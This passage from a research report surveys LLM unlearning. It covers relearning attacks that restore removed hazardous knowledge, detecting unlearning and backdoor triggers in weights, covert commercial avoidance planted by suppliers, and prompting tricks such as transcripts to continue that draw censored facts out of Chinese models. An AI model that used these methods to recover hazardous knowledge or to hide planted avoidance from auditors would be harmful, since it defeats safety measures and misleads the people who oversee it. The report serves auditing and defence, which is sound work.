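A simpler experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it forget them. They retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model produced the pair again in every trial if it had originally appeared seven times, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them in place, so restoring "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

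Retraining recovers suppressed knowledge best when the text is closely related to it. Retraining on women's names recovered the pair in 20% of trials, and retraining on gibberish did so in 9%. Measured recovery also depends on the test. After RMU, retraining easily restored correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences on the topic again.

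Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on very little text can restore much of the accuracy lost to unlearning. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition contained none of the hazardous material. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6% for the model unlearned with RMU and from 29.5% to 52.7% for the one unlearned with NPO, compared with 64.4% for the original model. When they did the same to a model they had trained to refuse such questions, as in ordinary safety training, its accuracy recovered to 57.0%. They conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

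### Testing facts that the retraining left out

One weakness of retraining as a test is that it may teach the model the facts the tester hopes to recover. Ten unrelated examples are unlikely to do so, but a longer run on relevant text might. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem.

They start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the true date had been 1949 and the training data had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

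I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after ordinary training and U is the unlearning procedure. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity helps to predict another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose facts that do not help predict one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and randomly divide them into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on T alone, and ask about V. If the model can now answer, the retraining cannot have taught it the answers, so they must have survived in the weights. The test works if unlearning has trained the model to avoid the subject in general, because retraining on T then undoes the avoidance for V too.

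The researchers applied the test to Llama-3-8B after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain term, by RMU, or by training on incorrect answers. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on those 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method.

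The recovery rate isn't adjusted for guessing, which gives 25% on questions with four options. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one recovers to 57%. The recovery rate is 88%, but the model has regained only 80% of its original lead over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the facts in T did not give away those in V. They invented names and birth years at random, then took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on T. The model scored at most 31.2% on V, not far above guessing. The study by Gupta and colleagues lacks this kind of comparison.

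When the researchers fine-tuned a model on these birth years and then unlearned them, recovery rates were below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on incorrect answers, but still high for RMU. Models also learn TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so results on TOFU may make unlearning look more durable than it is. A model would usually learn reports of a phone's faults during pretraining, and the evidence that knowledge survives unlearning is strongest for knowledge learned at that stage.

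A dishonest supplier might make a model hide one firm's faults but not similar facts about that firm's rivals. Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining could recover facts hidden selectively in this way. They built a model that hid some people's birthdays but not others', and left part of the network unchanged to ensure that the hidden dates stayed in the model. Before retraining, accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the remaining hidden ones to 83%.

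The test can show that knowledge has survived but cannot prove that it is gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model, retraining on some would not recover the others. The auditor also has to know enough about the hidden topic to write the retraining set. Writing one is easy for a declared subject such as virology, but for planted avoidance the auditor must first suspect the right product. It may also be hard to find independent facts about one product, since a report of a battery recall reveals a good deal about battery fires.

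### Why the knowledge comes back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain recovery by how a model's activations vary from text to text. They collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few dominant directions, common to many texts, accounted for most of the variation, while many minor directions each accounted for very little.

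Unlearning mainly shifted the activations along the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that shift. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions. The researchers derive an approximate rule for the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ_k² × T_r)

Here σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T_r is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If c × σ_k² is 0.5 for a dominant direction and 0.005 for a minor one, ten steps of retraining undo 99% of the change along the dominant direction and 5% along the minor one. The rule assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to training, and that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

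This would explain why retraining on some facts brings back others. If unlearning hides many facts by shifting the same few directions, retraining on any of them can shift those directions back.

The researchers used this idea to design a more durable method, minor component unlearning (MCU). It removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so more of the change happens in the minor directions. Adding MCU to RMU helped only slightly. After retraining, the model's accuracy on hazardous computer-security questions was 53.9% instead of 54.6%. MCU worked much better when combined with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each training step.

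The table shows percentage accuracy on facts left out of the retraining. The basic method, MLP Breaking, trains the model so that some of its activations no longer resemble their original values.

| Facts | Original model | Basic method, after retraining | With CIR, after retraining | With CIR and MCU, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous computer security | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
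| Hazardous biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Dates of historical events | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

With both additions, scores after retraining came close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge fell by less than two points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Removing random or middle-ranking directions instead of the dominant ones gave worse results, which supports the explanation. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether adversarial prompts or rounding could still recover the facts.

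### Unlearning that resists retraining

Singh and colleagues reached a similar result by changing the loss. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set and to keep its original word probabilities on the retain set. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one has a limit, so training cannot run away.

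JensUn also changes the model gradually at first. Let q be the probability the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The total size of the loss gradient with respect to the model's word scores is 2(1 − q) for a loss based on KL divergence alone, and q(1 − q) × log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. When q is 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The KL version therefore changes the model abruptly at the start, before the retain term has any effect, and the quality of the model's answers never fully recovers. JensUn does less damage and can train for longer.

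Singh and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 questions about five lesser-known historical subjects, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. They retrained the unlearned models on either unrelated general knowledge or the retain set, which covered related history. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model answered correctly in at least one wording, after a long unlearning run (400 steps). The original model scored 76%.

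| Method | Before retraining | After unrelated text | After related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The length of the run mattered. After only 200 steps of JensUn, retraining on related text brought the score back to 23%.

RMU also looks fairly durable here, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of what it had hidden when they retrained the model on part of the forgotten material, which is a harder test. Singh and colleagues ran the same kind of test on JensUn. They retrained the model on two of the five forgotten subjects and asked 60 questions about the other three. It answered three correctly after 200 steps and nine after 1,000. These are good results, but they come from one small model and a narrow set of facts. The correct answers could come from knowledge that survived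 unlearning, or from facts the model worked out from its new training.

### Leaving nothing to recover

A model may still hold knowledge even if its answers are indistinguishable from those of a model that never learned it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with arithmetic, where the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. An audit based only on a model's answers therefore cannot establish that knowledge is gone, however many questions the auditors ask.

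Lee and colleagues also trained a model with fresh random weights to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one, because its weights had never held the language. The researchers then used models unlearned by ordinary methods, including RMU, as teachers. The models trained on their outputs copied the forgetting and relearned much more slowly than the teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were weaker when the teacher's unlearning had been less clean.

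Distilling into fresh weights costs roughly as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair then requires more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It also made unlearning more durable on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge.

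Developers can avoid the problem by filtering the data before they train. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models trained without text about biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. The models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments), whereas ten examples were enough to undo RMU. But a developer has to decide what to filter before the expensive part of training begins, and Lee and colleagues consider it impractical to check such large datasets precisely.

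Distillation could also make planted avoidance durable without anyone intending it. Developers routinely distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If a supplier made a large model avoid mentioning a phone's faults and then distilled it, the smaller model would probably copy the avoidance without learning the facts. An auditor who had only the smaller model would then find nothing to recover. The experiments used languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so this is still untested for a few facts about one product.

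### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose an auditor retrains the supplier's model on published reports of some of the phone's faults, and the model then correctly describes other faults that the reports did not mention. If those descriptions are too specific to be guesses, the information was already in the model and something was keeping it out of the model's answers.

Recovering the information through retraining would not show who suppressed it or why. Retraining would have the same effect after an authorised removal of virology, after ordinary refusal training, and perhaps after accidental damage from removing another subject. However, the auditor could compare the recovered topics with the declared scope of the removal. The supplier's announcement would explain recovered knowledge of virology, but not of phone faults.

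The comparison is more informative if the supplier started from a public model. If that model readily describes the faults and the supplier's version does so only after retraining, the suppression must have arisen between the two. It could still be accidental, or the work of another company that handled the model.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret. The supplier may have removed the facts or suppressed them too deeply for the test to reach, or the auditor may have used weak prompts or the wrong retraining text. The model may also never have known about the faults, perhaps because they came to light after its training ended. A public starting model would help rule out this last possibility, and using several kinds of test would reduce the risk of being misled by a weak one. In practice, it may be impossible to tell removal from very deep suppression.

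Developers have good reason to want irreversible unlearning of dangerous knowledge, especially when they publish a model's weights. But the same methods would make planted avoidance harder to reverse. Xiao and colleagues warn that persistent unlearning could be misused to suppress beneficial knowledge or to conceal information needed to hold someone accountable. As these methods improve, auditors will recover less suppressed knowledge from the models of both honest and dishonest suppliers, and will have to rely more on signs that unlearning took place.

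## Can an auditor detect that a model has been unlearned, and on what?

Unlearning often leaves measurable traces in a model's outputs, activations or weights. An auditor can use these traces to tell that a model has been unlearned, sometimes even from its answers to unrelated questions. Finding out which topic the model was meant to forget is harder. The most accurate method requires the model's weights and a list of suspected questions. Another method needs no list, but it missed most questions about the forgotten topic in one of the three unlearned models its developers tested.

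If a supplier has already announced that it removed hazardous virology knowledge, the customer learns nothing new from evidence of unlearning. The customer would need to know whether the supplier also targeted something else, such as knowledge of a product's faults. Evidence of unlearning matters more when a supplier says it has removed nothing.

### Recognising an unlearned model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to recognise unlearned models. They gave the same prompts to a model and an unlearned copy of it, and used a separate language model to convert each response into a list of numbers. They then trained a small neural network to tell from these numbers which of the two models had written the response. In another version of the test, the classifier received activations instead of text, taken from the end of the model just before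 it calculates its scores for the next word.

The experiments covered four models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, and two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. The models had unlearned the hazardous knowledge that WMDP covers. Half of the classifier's training prompts came from WMDP and half from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The researchers then tested the classifier on new prompts from both sources and on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

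NPO was easy to detect. On Zephyr-7B, Chen and colleagues' classifier identified the source of 99–100% of responses from the text alone, even when the prompt had nothing to do with hazardous knowledge. RMU was easy to detect on hazardous topics, where the classifier was 93% accurate for Llama and 94% for Yi. On unrelated prompts, its accuracy varied widely. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy after RMU, using only the text. Guessing would score 50%.

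| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Ordinary conversations (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Yi-34B | 95.8 | 87.5 |

The largest model gave the clearest signal, and one of the two smallest gave almost none. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but four models from different developers are too few to show that size is the reason. Accuracy was lower on UltraChat for every model, probably because the classifier was not trained on prompts of that kind.

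Detection from activations was generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated prompts, even for Zephyr-7B after RMU. An auditor who can only read the model's answers may therefore miss a trace that is plain to one with access to its activations. For example, Yi-34B answered a question about clustering algorithms correctly and with a sensible explanation both before and after RMU, so a human reader would have had no reason to suspect the second answer.

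These figures are for single responses, but an auditor can collect many. If the classifier labels 79% of responses from either model correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 responses would be right more than 99% of the time. Voting does not help if the classifier does no better than chance, as seems to have been the case with text from Zephyr-7B.

### Where the traces lie

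The researchers looked for the direction along which the activations varied most and compared the two models along it to find out what the classifier was detecting. NPO had shifted the activations at the last layer, which helps explain why its use could be detected from the model's text. RMU had shifted them in earlier layers, near the weights it changed, but not at the last layer. In Yi-34B, this shift appeared in layers 13 to 15 when the model answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions.

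The classifier could still recognise RMU from the last layer's activations. Chen and colleagues made a two-dimensional map of these activations with a technique that can follow curved patterns, and the two models' activations fell into separate regions. They conclude that the last layer still contains the trace in a more complicated form. However, they had told the mapping program which model each activation came from. This can make groups look more distinct than they are, so the classifier's accuracy on new prompts is better evidence.

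Accuracy depended heavily on the training prompts. The Llama classifier, when trained only on responses to hazardous questions, scored 95.5% on new questions of that kind but only 51.8% on general knowledge. It had presumably learned what a damaged answer about viruses looks like, which doesn't help it judge an answer about history. Making the classifier more complex raised its accuracy on general knowledge only from 78.9% to 81.2%.

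### Unfamiliar models and methods

Training a classifier requires examples of models with and without unlearning. If the supplier started from a public model, an auditor can download it, apply unlearning to a copy and train a classifier on the pair. If the supplier built its own model, the auditor may have to use a classifier trained on other models. Chen and colleagues tested this with activations from RMU models. Classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi worked reasonably well on the other models, but the one trained on Llama did not.

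Unfamiliar unlearning methods may be a bigger problem. The study covered only RMU and NPO, which leave their clearest traces in different parts of the model, so a classifier trained on one could easily miss the other. Fine-tuning on inverted facts resembles neither. The study also used the same forgotten topic for training and testing, and that topic was very broad. Hiding what a model knows about one phone's battery fires would probably change it much less than removing its knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security.

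The classifier also only had to distinguish a model from an altered copy of it, so its accuracy does not show that it recognises unlearning in particular. Fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations, for example, would leave traces too. To avoid false alarms, an auditor would need to include models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes in the classifier's training examples.

### Picking the forgotten question from a list

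In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Deepak, Mou and colleagues tried to identify what a model had unlearned. In most of their experiments, they made Llama-2-7B unlearn a single question and its answer. The task was then to pick that question out of a list without knowing the answer. Some questions were about TOFU's invented authors, whom the model had learned about through fine-tuning, and others were about real public figures it had learned about in pretraining.

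Their best methods use the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss on a question would change if each weight changed slightly. Unlearning raises the loss on its target and leaves it almost unchanged on similar questions, which the researchers compare to a narrow bump in an otherwise smooth surface. The bump's height is a poor clue, because a naturally difficult question may have a higher loss. Its sides are unusually steep, though, and the gradient measures that steepness.

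A large gradient can have other causes, so they compared the adapter, which they had trained to do the unlearning, with the main weights, which they had left unchanged. For each question, they divided the size of the gradient in the adapter by its size in the main weights. Suppose a hard question produces gradients of 8 in both parts, and the forgotten question produces 6 in the adapter and 3 in the main weights. The hard question has larger gradients, but its ratio is 1, while the forgotten question's ratio is 2.

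The table shows how often each signal identified the forgotten question among five candidates, averaged over 101 unlearned models.

| Signal | What the auditor needs, besides the list | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 20.0 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the answers | The model's answers | 22.5 |
| Loss on the question | Word probabilities | 19.8 |
| Change in loss since unlearning | Word probabilities from the original and unlearned models | 49.3 |
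| Size of the gradient | The weights | 40.5 |
| Ratio of gradients | The weights, with the adapter kept separate | 99.0 |

The ratio was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates. Deepak and colleagues also tried it on 30 models without a shortlist. They ranked all the public figures in the dataset, kept the three most suspicious, and ranked the questions about those three. This found the forgotten question among 2,878 possibilities in 27 of the 30 models. An auditor could similarly rank a list of companies, then rank questions about the products of the most suspicious ones.

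More thorough unlearning was easier to detect. Unlearning 20 related questions instead of one, or training for longer, widened the gap in score between the target and the next candidate. This should help an auditor, because a supplier would need more than one example to suppress everything a model knows about a product's faults.

The 99% figure depends on conditions an auditor may not have. If a supplier merges the adapter into the main weights before delivery, the auditor can no longer calculate the ratio directly. Gradients in the main weights alone identified the target only 33% of the time. The researchers did not test models unlearned by changing all their weights, although they found that the size of the adapter made little difference.

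The list in the test also always contained exactly one forgotten question. A ranking always has a top entry, even for a model that has forgotten nothing, so an auditor would need to know what scores look like in models without unlearning. Nearly all the experiments used gradient ascent with a retain term. Deepak and colleagues suggest that training a model on plausible alternative answers might leave less of a trace. If they are right, inverted facts would be harder to find with this detection method.

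### Comparing the weights

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents WeightWatch, a method that doesn't require the auditor to specify in advance what to look for. It searches the weights for the strongest effects of fine-tuning, then searches for inputs that trigger them. The auditor needs both the released model and the base model the supplier started from.

The auditor first subtracts the base weights from the released weights, as when calculating a task vector. The following example uses a single two-by-two weight matrix.

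| | Base weights | Released weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.0, 0.50 | 1.6, 0.42 | 0.6, −0.08 |
| Second row | 0.2, 1.00 | 1.0, 1.06 | 0.8, 0.06 |

Next comes the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by size. If ΔW is the difference, the decomposition is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

In each part, v is an input direction, u is the output direction that it affects, and σ is the strength of the effect. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row. In the example, the values are

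σ₁ = 1, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0)

σ₂ = 0.1, u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), v₂ = (0, 1)

An input of (1, 0) therefore changes the output by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, while an input of (0, 1) changes it by (−0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1. Fine-tuning mainly changed this matrix's output along u₁, so the auditor watches that direction. In a real model, Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

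The auditor then runs ordinary conversations through the released model and measures how closely its activations line up with each direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which for activations h is

(h · u) / (‖h‖ × ‖u‖)

The cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a direction is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lowest and highest values across all the conversations define the normal range for that direction. If the range for u₁ is −0.4 to 0.5, the method flags a new prompt that produces the activations (4, 3), which have a similarity of 0.96, but passes one that produces (4, −3), which have a similarity of 0.

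Watching many directions increases the risk of false alarms. If the auditor watches t directions and has already seen n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance of wrongly flagging the next one is at most about

2t / n

An ordinary input is as likely as any other to have the lowest or highest value along a direction, so its chance of falling outside the range set by n inputs is 2/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the chance of falling outside at least one range is at most 4%. The actual rates in the main experiments were below 2%, presumably because the same unusual inputs tend to fall outside several ranges at once.

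### Backdoors and forgotten topics

The researchers tested WeightWatch on models with backdoors and on three unlearned models. The unlearned models were the Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, Zephyr-7B after RMU, and Llama-3-8B with "circuit breakers", training that disrupts the model's activations when a user asks for harmful content. For these tests, the researchers set the normal ranges using UltraChat conversations, after a language model had removed those about the forgotten topic. The table shows the percentage of cases that WeightWatch flagged, counting both the prompt and the model's response.

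| Model | Questions on the forgotten topic | Ordinary conversations | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.00 | 1.79 | 0.72 |
| RMU | 36.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.42 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

For backdoors, Zhong and Raghunathan report that in eight of nine set-ups the method flagged 93% to 100% of responses to prompts with a trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They suggest that two of that set-up's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. But when they repeated the test with rare words, the method still flagged only 70% of responses, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

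The paper only partly explains why forgotten topics are harder to detect than triggers. It treats a trigger as a specific string of text, and unlearning as a more general change in behaviour. An appendix shows that training a matrix repeatedly on one fixed input changes it along a single input direction, which the SVD would pick out immediately. A trigger is close to this case because the same few words recur in every example. Virology questions have much less in common, so the changes they cause may spread over more directions.

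Harmful content is also a broad subject, yet WeightWatch flagged 95% of it in the circuit-breaker model, so breadth alone doesn't account for the low figure for RMU. The researchers do not explain this difference. Some harmless biology may have stayed in the ordinary conversations and widened the range, as they believe the common trigger words did, but they did not test this.

The directions do seem to be connected with the unlearning, even in the RMU model. When the method flags an input, it can also remove the part of the activations that lies along the flagged direction:

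h − (h · u)u

In the example above, this changes (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), which is at right angles to u₁. With looser settings, which also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations, this correction raised the RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. After the correction, the Harry Potter model mentioned the books again but wrongly named R.L. Stine as their author.

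### Searching for an unknown topic

The detection rate matters most when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 test questions concern the hidden topic. At the circuit-breaker model's rates, the method would flag 19 of them along with about 90 ordinary questions. At the RMU model's rates, it would flag 7 along with about 74 ordinary questions. The auditor would then have to work out the topic that only a minority of the flagged questions share.

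Zhong and Raghunathan tried a search of this kind. They ran conversations between real users and chatbots through the three unlearned models and examined the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these mentioned "Harry Potter", compared with at most four for any other model they examined, so an auditor with no prior suspicion could have noticed this.

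The RMU model gave a weaker clue to what it had unlearned. "Virus" appeared in 30 of its most extreme conversations, compared with seven to nine for three popular public models. But "cooking" appeared in 79, also more than for the public models, and nobody had tried to make the model forget cooking. The researchers warn against comparing these counts too closely because they used fewer conversations for the unlearned models. The RMU model's unlearning also showed when it responded with gibberish to a news article about West Nile virus. A model trained to give fluent false answers would not provide this clue.

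The search works only if the hidden topic comes up in the conversations, so an auditor looking for commercial steering would need to add questions about many companies and products. Even then, the topic may not stand out. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, a model whose developers publish their training data, but none of the descriptions that GPT-5.1 wrote for OLMo's leading directions mentioned politics. WeightWatch also picks up harmless habits. The descriptions for Alibaba's Qwen mentioned emojis several times, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emojis in half of its responses to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

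A supplier that knew about the method could rearrange the model's internal numbering so that subtracting the base weights gave a meaningless result. But the unusually large difference would itself be a warning sign.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they require from a supplier, and an auditor with little access can learn little about the target.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
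|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on responses (Chen and colleagues) | The model's answers and training examples from similar models | Whether the model has undergone unlearning | Can miss RMU on unrelated prompts |
| Classifier on activations (Chen and colleagues) | The model's activations and training examples from similar models | Whether the model has undergone unlearning | Untested on methods other than RMU and NPO |
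| Ratio of gradients (Deepak and colleagues) | The weights, a separate adapter and a list of suspected questions | Which question on the list the model unlearned | Names a suspect even if there is none |
| WeightWatch (Zhong and Raghunathan) | The released weights, the base weights and ordinary conversations | Which inputs set off the strongest effects of fine-tuning | Missed most questions on the forgotten topic after RMU |

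WeightWatch is less reliable without the base model. With it, Zhong and Raghunathan flagged at least 99% of responses with triggers on each of five models with backdoors. When they applied the SVD directly to the released weights instead, the method worked perfectly on two of the models, flagged fewer than half of these responses on two others, and flagged only 7% on the last, while raising false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations. A customer may not be able to get the base model if the supplier trained it privately.

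A model's answers can sometimes reveal what it was made to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs forgotten prompts from a model's responses and the prompts in its retain set. The method combines possible subjects with the wording of retained prompts, looks for responses that resemble refusals, and focuses its remaining questions on the most likely subjects. However, an outside auditor would rarely have the retain set, and a model that answers falsely instead of refusing would give the method much less evidence.

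### When a trace exposes private data

If a hospital has a patient's record removed from a model, someone with the weights and a list of patients might use the gradients to work out whose record it was, even if the model no longer reveals anything in the record. Deepak and colleagues compare this to the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide information draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues found that, once they knew a model had undergone unlearning, they could use statistics of the model's word probabilities to identify forgotten data with more than 70% accuracy.

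Comparing a model before and after unlearning increases the risk that removed data will be exposed. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that someone who can query both versions can infer whether a particular text was removed, and that an attacker with the weights can reconstruct removed texts. The risk remains with exact unlearning, where the developer retrains the model from scratch. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) presents an attack that extracts removed data even then, if the attacker can see both versions' word scores.

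An honest developer therefore has good reason to withhold the earlier version of a model, or to choose an unlearning method that leaves few traces. Either choice would also make planted avoidance harder to find. An auditor could agree to keep the results confidential, but if the developer publishes both sets of weights, anyone can make the same comparison.

Some developers may also want a hidden trace so that they can later prove where a model came from. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses unlearning to make a model less likely to give certain answers to a small set of secret prompts. The owner then checks for this drop in probability in a suspected copy. An auditor who found such a mark would have found real, undisclosed unlearning, but its purpose would be to protect the model from theft.

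## What have tests of politically censored models shown?

Several Chinese developers train their language models to censor politically sensitive subjects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The developers also publish their models' weights, so outsiders can study deliberate avoidance in released systems. No source shows that the developers used unlearning to produce this avoidance, and the censorship is widely known, so it is not fully covert.

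Researchers can still use these models to test whether a method draws out knowledge that a developer has actually suppressed, so they don't have to build an artificial model that hides something.

### A test with known answers

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers and used 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

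To establish what a full and truthful answer would contain, they then collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, and split them into single facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and a Google model judged it correct. This gave them more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts included candles and the image of "Tank Man".

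Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, answered each test question ten times. A judge model decided whether each answer was a refusal. If it wasn't, the judge scored its accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100 and marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. The researchers also pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered if the answers mentioned it more often than they contradicted it.

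When asked normally, Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 on average and contradicted at least one reference fact in 36.6% of its answers. The smaller model scored 17.2 and contradicted at least one in 45.4%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0, but it had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers. Outright refusals were less common than contradictions, at 6.4% for Qwen3-32B and 17.6% for the smaller model.

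### Drawing out true answers

Two of the most effective methods changed only the model's input text. One put 16 questions on unrelated subjects, each with a truthful answer, before the real question. The other dropped the chat format and gave the model a transcript to continue, in which a censored AI had dodged the question and an unbiased one was about to answer it. The table shows the percentage of reference facts recovered from ten answers.

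| Model | Asked normally | After 16 unrelated examples | As a transcript to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 | 49.7 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

Both methods also worked on the last three models, which are much larger and more capable than the first two. Because these models are so large, the researchers did not try methods on them that need access to the weights.

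Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model to be honest in general, for example to admit that an earlier answer was misleading, worked best for that model. It raised the share of recovered facts from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must already have held the facts.

No method removed all the false answers. Qwen3-32B still contradicted a reference fact in 20.7% of its answers with the 16 examples and in 16.9% with the transcript. The best result was for DeepSeek-R1, where the transcript reduced the figure from 37.6% to 5.6%.

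Some of these methods seem to work by weakening the censorship, not by encouraging honesty. Filling the conversation with ordinary chat on random subjects also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies, helped too, but most of the benefit disappeared when a DeepSeek model rewrote the replies. An auditor could use these unrelated examples without suspecting anything in particular. The transcript is less neutral because it describes a Chinese AI as censoring its answers. An auditor looking for an unknown commercial bias would not know what to write in its place.

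### Judging its own answers

The researchers also tested whether a censored model can recognise its own false answers. They counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 50, mentioned more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They excluded answers that fit neither definition. They measured each detection method by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers it flags and the share of truthful answers it passes. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

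The simplest method worked best for Qwen3-32B. The researchers showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was correct. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and 8.3% of the truthful ones, a balanced accuracy of 86.3%. GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8% on the same answers, so the censored model judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model. The gap was wider for the smaller model, which reached 83.2% on its own answers against GPT-4.1 mini's 96.3%, mainly because it flagged 29% of its truthful answers.

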